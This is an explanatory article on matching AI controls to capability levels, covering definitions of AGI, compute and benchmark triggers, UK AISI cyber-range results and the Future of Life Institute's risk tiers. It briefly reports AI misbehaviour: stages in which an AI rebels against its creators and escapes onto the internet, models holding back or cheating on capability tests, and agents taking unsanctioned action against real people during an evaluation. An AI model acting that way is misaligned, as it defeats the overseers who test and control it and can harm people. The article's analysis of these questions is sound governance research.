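# Matching AI controls to AI capability: matrices that pair narrow, general and superintelligent systems with technical, national and international responses

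## What a level-by-response matrix is

A level-by-response matrix is a table that matches ways of controlling artificial intelligence to how capable the AI is. The rows are levels of capability and the columns are kinds of control. Each cell holds the control that the table's author recommends for one level. The plainest version has three rows and three columns, and with one example in each cell it looks like this:

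| Level of AI | Technical control | National control | International control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent | Run the system sealed off from all networks | Ban training above a fixed amount of computation | A treaty that halts development until it is safe to go on |
| General | Build in an off-switch that nobody can remove | Require a state authority to approve the safety plan before training | Licensing under safety standards that states share |
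| Narrow | Test a medical tool for errors that fall mostly on one group of patients | Audit the tool before hospitals use it | Common ethical principles |

The bottom row, for narrow systems, contains familiar responses. For example, the developer of software that looks for tumours in medical scans can check whether it misses more tumours in some groups of patients than in others. There is a literature on how to do this. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a survey of research on bias in AI, covers 692 publications and treats health and clinical systems as one of five fields. A government agency can audit the software before hospitals buy it. Internationally, states have shared principles such as UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, one of several instruments that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists.

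A general system might read the scans, write the hospital's software and also help someone design a toxin, so the middle row has stricter controls. The off-switch and the approval before training come from *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The licensing comes from *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal that would leave low-risk AI without internationally coordinated regulation.

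For the top row, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) lists sealing a system off, or "boxing", among existing ideas for making a single AI safe. The ban is again from the Future of Life Institute, which would prohibit any system trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations until states agree to lift the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes the treaty, which would halt dangerous advances in capability but leave people free to use current, safe applications. World leaders at the United Nations also called in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but added that the urgency of the situation requires practical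 solutions.

The grid seems to have no single source. It combines several schemes, each of which covers part of it. The closest in layout is probably the table in Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, which has rows for narrow, "young" and "mature" AI. Its columns are for who or what causes a catastrophe, and its cells list catastrophes rather than responses. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that tries to map the whole field, groups proposals by type (pauses, licensing, new domestic institutions, multilateral agreements) rather than by capability level.

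### The three levels

Narrow AI performs one task or a small family of tasks, whether well or badly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow because it has no wider use, even though it does that job better than any human. Jerome Glenn, a futurist who heads a think tank called the Millennium Project, gave similar examples in slides for a meeting at the OECD. *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Glenn, 2021) lists lip reading, face recognition and chess among the things that narrow AI often does better and faster than people.

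Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio similarly describes it as human-level capability across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills, and says machines have already reached human level in natural language. Definitions differ, sometimes enough to move a system to a different row of the matrix.

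Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans, singly or together, in nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition is close to the wording of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The Millennium Project instead uses the word for an AGI that has become independent of humans and develops its own purposes without their understanding or control. A system that outdid every scientist alive but still stopped when its operators told it to would be superintelligent under the first definition but not the second. The first definition is more useful for a table of controls, because if escape from control is part of what the word means, no technical control of a superintelligence can succeed and the top-left cell is empty by definition.

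Some systems fall between the rows. *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* (Glenn, 2023) put "general-purpose" systems such as ChatGPT and Gato in a grey area between narrow and general. Gato, a DeepMind network, could perform 604 tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Two years later Glenn counted generative AI that writes code and makes pictures as narrow, and left AI agents in the grey area. So the systems most people now call "AI" are either at the very edge of the bottom row or in no row.

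Some schemes label the rows by risk instead. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that fix in advance which measures apply to a system. Deciding in advance is a large part of the appeal of any such table, because a developer or government that has written down what it will do at a given level has less room to avoid doing it when a system reaches that level. The other part is that rules can be proportionate. The Future of Life Institute wants tiers so that light rules can apply to harmless systems and heavy ones to the rest.

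### The three kinds of control

A technical control is a measure built into a system or its operation, such as a filter on its answers, monitoring of its use, or protection of its weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to copy the model). A national control is a binding rule of one state or of the European Union, such as a requirement for registration, audits or licensing, a liability rule, or a ban. An international control is a commitment between states, such as a treaty, a shared limit or an inspection body.

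The columns differ mainly in how far each control reaches. Turchin and colleagues call a solution "local" if it affects only one AI and "global" if it affects any AI that anyone might build. Aligning or boxing a particular system is local because, however well it works, another developer can build a system without it. A local solution can become global through some outside mechanism, and their first example is an international agreement. On this view, even an excellent technical control doesn't remove the need for national and international ones.

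One measure can also belong in all three columns. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limiting AGI, describes hardware that reports how much computation it performs to its custodian and to an international agency. The agency and the member states agree on a limit, which then has legal force in each of those states. The meter is a technical control, the law is a national one, and the agreement is an international one, and each has little effect without the others.

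Voluntary company policies fit the grid badly. A developer's promise to test its models and hold back dangerous ones is not part of the system, and no state enforces it. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, accepts that such measures can move faster than regulation, but argues that companies may lack the incentive to account for harm to the rest of society, and that competition may make them less cautious. Yet these policies contain some of the most detailed commitments. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored governance texts on how seriously they treat each kind of risk, with 1 meaning roughly that a text mentions it. On keeping AI under control, the policy of the developer Anthropic scored 2.3 and the EU's AI Act 1.3; on security and conflict, they scored 2.3 and 0.5. One author assigned these scores, so the exact figures deserve little weight,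 but a grid with no place for company policies would leave out the detailed commitments they contain.

### Ethics and security

People who work on the harms of AI divide, roughly, into two camps. Ethics covers bias, privacy and accountability: whether a system treats groups unfairly, what happens to personal data, who answers for mistakes. Security covers misuse, theft and loss of control. (Researchers often say "safety" for much of what policy writers call security, particularly for loss of control.)

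Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out the 6,442 papers on ethics or safety from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The split may be weaker than that figure suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work. That test is crude, though, since a single stray keyword is enough to count an author as mixed.

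The camps also disagree over priorities. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Engineers complain that "justice" and "inclusivity" are hard to turn into instructions for building a model. Sorting by level can avoid this dispute by giving each camp its own rows. Bias and accountability go at the bottom, with the narrow systems already in use, and weapons, theft and escape go higher up. The Future of Life Institute's conditions for releasing an AGI fit this pattern, since they include cybersecurity, controllability, an off-switch and resistance to malicious use, but not fairness.

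This placement is too tidy, though. *Whose fairness?* gives large language models a field of their own, so bias research is not confined to the lowest level. Turchin and Denkenberger put narrow AI in dangerous biotechnology, a security problem, in their lowest row. Glenn's list of AGI risks includes inequality and loss of privacy. The placement shows which concerns authors attach to which systems, but it is not evidence of where the harms occur.

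### Glenn's three kinds of AI

Glenn has argued for years that different levels of AI need different rules, most fully in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, a 2025 article in the journal *Horizons*. He writes that narrow, general and super AI have "very different impacts and vastly different national and international regulatory requirements" because the danger comes from different sources. With earlier technologies, it came mainly from people who misused them. AGI could also do harm by acting independently, so regulation has to cover the system as well as its users. Superintelligence, as Glenn defines it, sets its own goals and cannot be regulated.

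Glenn explains this by comparing AI to a child growing up. Narrow AI is like a young child, whose parents decide what to wear, what to eat and when to sleep. AGI is like a teenager, whose parents no longer control those things but still have some control. Superintelligence is like an adult, whose parents have no control. Parents who want to raise a good adult therefore have to concentrate on the transition from childhood to adolescence, and by the same reasoning governments have to concentrate on the transition from narrow AI to AGI. Glenn repeats the comparison almost unchanged in *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* (2026).

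This gives a different grid from the one above. It has no direct controls on superintelligence and relies instead on rules for AGI, such as national licences and a UN convention, which have to be in place early enough to shape whatever comes next. The comparison with children is weakest on growth, since children grow up whatever their parents do, whereas AI systems have advanced because companies chose to train bigger and better ones. Glenn expects AGI to rewrite its own code and become steadily more intelligent, and the comparison holds much better if that is right. If it is wrong, governments, unlike parents, can choose to stop development before superintelligence.

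Turchin and Denkenberger also support the premise, but on different grounds. They argue that different catastrophes dominate at each level, and that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people around it. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a contrasting view that some policy for AGI can build on what governments have already set up for narrow AI, such as the bipartisan AI Caucus in the US Congress. The two views are partly compatible, because a group of legislators can study AI of every level, whereas a bias test for a tumour detector doesn't show whether an AGI will accept shutdown. "Vastly different" seems about right for technical controls but overstated for institutions. Glenn supports the claim largely with expert opinion, which the Millennium Project collected through surveys.

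### Four assumptions

The grid depends on four assumptions: each system has one level, someone can measure that level in time, risk rises with level, and each level has a control that works.

Assigning each system a single level can group very different systems together. The Future of Life Institute rates systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts how many of the three are high. AlphaFold is superb at a single task, while GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. Each scores one, so both fall in the same tier and are subject to the same kind of audit.

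Measuring a system's capability early enough is harder for some columns than for others. A developer can add a filter in weeks, but Glenn wrote in 2023 that an international AGI treaty and the system to enforce it might take ten or twenty years or more, when some experts already expected AGI within ten to twenty years. Measuring capability only when the system arrives is much too late for the international column. The measurement may also track the wrong thing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reported on a discussion whose participants thought that definitions based on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, or work on its own over long periods.

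The third assumption, that risk rises with level, is fairly intuitive. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers, links increasingly capable systems to worse risks from cyberattacks, manipulation and the spread of weapons. But AIGI (2025), a governance research group at Oxford, points out that the threat also depends on the users' capability and environment, which are not properties of the system. Turchin and Denkenberger also question the assumption. They think the danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when some AI gains global power, then declines.

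The Future of Life Institute says of AGI that "we have no idea how to control it". Its table's entry for AGI nonetheless requires the developer to prove mathematically that the system will remain controllable and will never resist being turned off. Until somebody produces such a proof for an AGI, the requirement has the same effect as a ban. The institute hopes that AI will soon be able to write code together with proofs that the code does what its users specified.

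## How levels are defined and how a system is placed in one

A rule for AGI takes effect only once somebody decides that a particular system is AGI. That decision requires a definition of the level and a trigger, a measured fact that places a system at the level and activates its controls. Several of the definitions are careful, but they conflict, and most lack a trigger.

### DeepMind's grid

The most detailed definition of the rows comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and argued that a usable one must cover both how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. Their "Levels of AGI" grid has performance down the side and scope across the top, with examples from 2023.

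| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | Not yet achieved |
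| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators such as Imagen | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Superintelligence, not yet achieved |

The percentiles are relative to people who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so it was an Emerging AGI overall.

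Older uses of "AGI" fall at different levels of the grid, so two governments could agree to regulate AGI but mean systems three levels apart. Two researchers had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGIs, which corresponds to Level 1. Many academic definitions fit Level 2. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Level 4.

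Autonomy is a separate axis from capability. Morris and colleagues think that rising capability makes more autonomy possible, but that people still choose how much to allow.

| Autonomy | Who does what | Level at which the arrangement becomes likely | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The human does everything | None | None |
| 1. Tool | The human controls the task and AI automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of human skills |
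| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and the human guides it | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs |
| 5. Agent | AI works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misaligned goals, concentration of power |

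The last row now looks too cautious about timing. By late 2026 a model could attack a simulated company network for fifteen hours without human help, even though nobody had shown that it beat 99% of skilled adults at most tasks. The separation is still useful for designing controls, because the owner of a very capable system can still choose to run it as a tool, and a rule can require that.

The grid doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them a system has to pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, and decline to name a figure. They also point out that to show a system is not at some level, one only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level requires success on most of a broad set of tasks, to which testers keep adding. A developer who wants to keep a system out of a regulated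 row therefore has less to prove than someone who wants to place it there.

Three years later, a group that included some of the same researchers replaced the single level with a profile across ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would set private tasks for each faculty, have an independent party check them, give the same tasks to a sample of people, and report what percentage of those people the system beats.

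The sample represents all adults with at least a secondary education, whereas the 2023 grid used adults skilled at the task. Most adults can't program, so a model could beat nearly all of the broader sample at writing code and still be worse than an average programmer.

Burnell and colleagues judge that existing benchmarks are not good enough to fill in the profile, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The three profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. As a result, placing a real system in either of DeepMind's two published frameworks still requires informed guesswork.

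### Stages and percentages

Turchin and Denkenberger define their levels by events. Narrow AI does not improve itself. Young AI is more capable than most humans, improves itself, and passes through up to four stages: "seed" AI, which probably still has human help; the "treacherous turn", when it rebels against its creators; "jailed" AI, which has rebelled but not escaped; and "hidden" AI, which has escaped onto the internet but is not yet strong enough to take over. Mature AI has taken over the Earth and may later spread through the galaxy.

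Classifying AI by these stages works well for listing catastrophes, which is its intended purpose, but it is nearly useless for triggering controls. Most of the stages are events that controls should prevent. A licensing law, for example, should be drafted before anyone observes a treacherous turn. The hidden AI stage can't trigger a control if the AI hides well enough to go undetected.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives a system a percentage score based on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that underlies most modern IQ tests. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

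GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving what it knows, and 3 for speed. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, but no score for a 2026 model seems to have been published.

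The total score leaves out information a regulator would want. The abilities are weighted equally, so a system that remembers nothing from one day to the next loses as many points as one that can't do any mathematics. The test also covers musical rhythm but not breaking into computer networks. That is reasonable for a measure of human-like intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring cognitive abilities rather than specialised know-how. But it means a system could become much more dangerous without its score changing.

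### One model in several rows

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how much a system's level depends on the definition used. OpenAI's own scheme, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical thresholds for particular dangers. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity at launch. The other three schemes are older than the model, so its level in each of them is inferred.

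| Scheme | What decides the row | Likely place of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General, at Competent level or above |
| AGI percentage score | Marks on ten human abilities | Below AGI unless it has full marks on all ten |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Self-improvement and escape from control | Narrow, or at most the seed stage of young AI |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Specific dangerous capabilities | Critical for cybersecurity |

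The first placement is the least certain because it depends on which tasks a tester picks, but GPT-5 already had full marks for writing and mathematics a year earlier. If a law required a licence for every "general" system, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably need one under DeepMind's definition but not under the two below it. OpenAI's scheme puts the model in its top row for hacking whether or not it is an AGI.

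Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several definitions of AGI. The claim held under definitions that count task performance, but not under the psychometric approach or one that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts may have changed. The political point probably still holds that whoever chooses the definition also chooses when the duties begin. At the moment, that is often the company that will have to carry them out.

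### Training compute

OpenAI sets a trigger by naming a specific capability and testing for it. A trigger that is much easier to measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The usual estimate is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶, which would take a model roughly three times as large with three times as much data.

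A developer can calculate how much compute training a system will take before renting any chips. Compute is therefore the only trigger that can activate controls before the system exists, and it takes almost no effort to apply.

A threshold based on training compute fails because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers get the same ability from fewer operations, so more capable systems gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Users can also apply more computation after training by letting the model work longer on each problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with training compute unchanged, raising the budget on one simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

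Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, weakens the measure further. The small model picks up much of the large one's skill, but its own training can stay well under the compute threshold unless the rule also counts the operations that produced the answers. I think compute thresholds are still worth having as a cheap way to decide which developers must run more expensive tests.

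### Benchmarks and dangerous-capability evaluations

Because a benchmark's tasks and answers are fixed, a developer can run one in hours on any version of a model, as soon as that version exists. But even good benchmarks become too easy as models improve. Models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so a threshold on it would no longer distinguish between strong models. Public questions also leak into training data, and a model's results on the same task can vary widely between attempts.

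Naming a benchmark is not enough to set a threshold. CyberGym tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues report a top success rate of about 20% on its full set of 1,507 tasks, but 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own software. Whether a rule that took effect at "50% on CyberGym" applied to GPT-5.5 would depend on who ran the test and how.

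A dangerous-capability evaluation is more direct because testers ask the model to do the harmful thing itself, in a simulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models for hacking this way since 2023. Such tests ideally come before release, and they need specialists, secure computers and sometimes months of preparation. They can also do harm. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

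A model may score too low on a capability test because the testers gave it too little time or poor tools, or because it deliberately held back. It may also score too high by cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A system's placement also depends on which tasks are used to test it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of an earlier Astra model against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. Because it did better on Hard than on Medium, the labels are at best a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model, and a model might reach a threshold set at "Hard" before one set at "Medium".

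### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. This puts different tasks on one scale. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses mostly software tasks and a reliability of 50%. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

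The human comparison takes the most work, because at least one person, and preferably several, has to do each task, even one that takes 27 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a similar measure for hacking, but with a stricter reliability requirement of 80%. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks could no longer be used to find its limit.

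AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. The published numbers therefore understate what the models can do, as AISI acknowledges. AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two models exceeded both trends.

A horizon is useful as a trigger because a government can estimate in advance when models will reach it. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in nine months or so. That might be enough time to prepare a national rule, but it is much less than the decade or more that Glenn expects an AGI treaty to take. The disadvantage is that a horizon measures how long tasks are, not how dangerous they are, so a long accounting project and a long cyberattack count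 the same.

### The UK cyber ranges, April to December 2026

Thresholds based on dangerous capabilities can go out of date within months, as AISI's cyber ranges show. These are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The model had a budget of 100 million tokens and faced no defenders. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, not on that equipment.

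A newer version of the same model finished both ranges by May. AISI then built harder ones, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
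| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

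An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported.

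The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which makes sense for measuring capability, but a member of the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff would be harder to attack, though nobody knows by how much. The range was still hard enough that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

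AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. A model meets that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Zero Energy is good evidence for the second ability. Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges leave some doubt about the first, so the rating would be much harder to defend if the threshold required both.

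Safeguards also protect only the models that have them. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models that can beat Zero Energy could be freely available by mid-2027. But AISI warns that the gap may not hold for the most recent jumps in ability.

### A threshold with a confidence bound

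Companies don't agree on where the cyber threshold is. Anterola and colleagues (July 2026) compared three of them. OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much extra harm the model would cause, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing DeepMind's, and an outsider can't easily check whether it has crossed either.

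The proposed remedy is a common minimum that every company would have to meet, measured in the same way. For cyberattacks, the minimum has several levels, from assisted attacks, to finding flaws independently, to complete attacks on hardened targets. A system reaches the lowest level if it can complete a test called The Last Ones at all. Testers set a budget of 100 million tokens, keep the software around the model the same, and announce the number of attempts in advance.

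Ten attempts are not many, and one lucky success could decide the result. Anterola and colleagues therefore state the rule on a lower confidence bound: a model crosses the threshold when the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its success rate is above zero. This bound is the lowest true rate that remains reasonably compatible with what the testers saw. At the usual 95% level, for a single success in *n* attempts, it is the rate *p* that solves

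1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025.

For one success in ten attempts, *p* is about 0.25%. It is above zero for one success in any number of attempts, so the rule is equivalent to requiring at least one success, and a lucky one is enough to meet it. Fixing the number of attempts matters more, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty.

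A lower bound would make a real difference if it had to exceed a higher rate, such as 5%. A model would then need three successes in ten attempts, which give a lower bound of 6.7%, because two give only 2.5%. GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times out of 10 in AISI's figures but 2 out of 10 in OpenAI's, so it would pass on one set of figures and fail on the other. Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold of zero partly because they would have to justify any other number. They also point out that no model had completed the range before 2026, so the first success marked a real change.

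A model of expected harm supports the threshold. For each type of attack, the model multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. It compares the total harm with and without AI, then adjusts for how widely the AI is available. For an AI as capable as Mythos Preview, the estimate implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of the public level.

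These dollar figures are illustrative. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the starting estimate of $500 billion of cybercrime a year could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The lowest level doesn't depend on these figures. The calculation still shows that a capability threshold alone isn't enough to decide which controls are sufficient, because the same model is far more dangerous as a free download than inside one company.

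The method has limits in other areas. For biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to set any number. For AI that automates AI research, the proposal is to track the usual rate of progress and act when a model breaks the trend.

### Safeguards before confirmation

OpenAI acted before it had a confirmed result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. It moved testing into isolated environments, strengthened protection of the weights and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work that didn't yet meet the new standards. AISI published supporting results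 almost four months later.

One reason to work in this order is that the model exists throughout the testing period, so someone could steal it, or it could do damage inside the company, long before release. Tests also tend to establish only a minimum level of ability, because a larger token budget, better tools or a newer version can reveal abilities that an earlier test missed. A model's failure to complete an attack is therefore weak evidence that it is unable to. Finally, a developer can recover from the delay caused by a false alarm but can't reverse the theft of a model.

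"Cannot rule out" is a much looser standard than a measured threshold. It relies on the developer's own judgement, and a company under pressure could rule out more than it should. A cautious company also loses time to any rival that waits for proof. A shared minimum would reduce that disadvantage, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that no regulator yet has the power to enforce one.

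## Published schemes, cell by cell

Placing a system in a row of the matrix is useful only if the response to it is specified. Three published schemes specify responses, but they control different things. The Future of Life Institute's scheme sets conditions for training and releasing a system. The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, proposed in 2026, covers who may use it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 grades uses of AI by risk and lists measures against each kind of risk.

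### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute published five risk tiers in February 2025 and compared them to the five classes of drugs in US law. A system's tier depends on whether its autonomy, generality and intelligence are each strong or weak.

Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out multi-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, can do things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and can learn new tasks. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

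The number of strong properties gives the tier, from 0 to 3. Tier 4 ignores all three properties and depends only on compute.

| Tier | Trigger | Condition for training | Condition for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No property is strong | None | None |
| 1 | One is strong | None | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two are strong | Registration with the developer's national authority | National authorities approve an assessment that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level |
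| 3 | All three are strong | The developer's national authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | National authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

The evidence required for deployment gets stricter with each tier. In Tier 1, auditors try to make the system misbehave, both from outside and with access to its internal workings. In Tier 2, the company must quantify the risk. The institute's precedent is nuclear power, where the US allows a plant only if the company's study puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. The institute gives no figure for AI and leaves the permitted level of risk to national authorities. In Tier 3, the company needs a mathematical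 proof, not just a low probability.

Only Tier 4 contains an international control. A developer needs only one country's permission to train a system, but it needs permission to deploy the system from every country where people can use it. Each government could therefore keep a system out of its own territory without a treaty.

Exceeding either limit in Tier 4 would break the rule, so even a small model would be banned if it ran on enough hardware. Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a computer would perform 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Because no other criteria apply in this tier, the ban would also cover a huge weather model, while a superintelligence trained with little compute would stay in Tier 3.

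### AlphaFold, GPT-3, o3 and a late-2026 agent

The Future of Life Institute places AlphaFold and GPT-3 in Tier 1 as examples, for opposite reasons. It places OpenAI's o3, which works through problems step by step before answering, in Tier 2 because o3 is general and can answer doctoral-level science questions. The last row of the table applies the same rule to GPT-6.2 Astra.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
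|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| GPT-3 | Weak | Strong | Weak | 1 |
| o3 | Weak | Strong | Strong | 2 |
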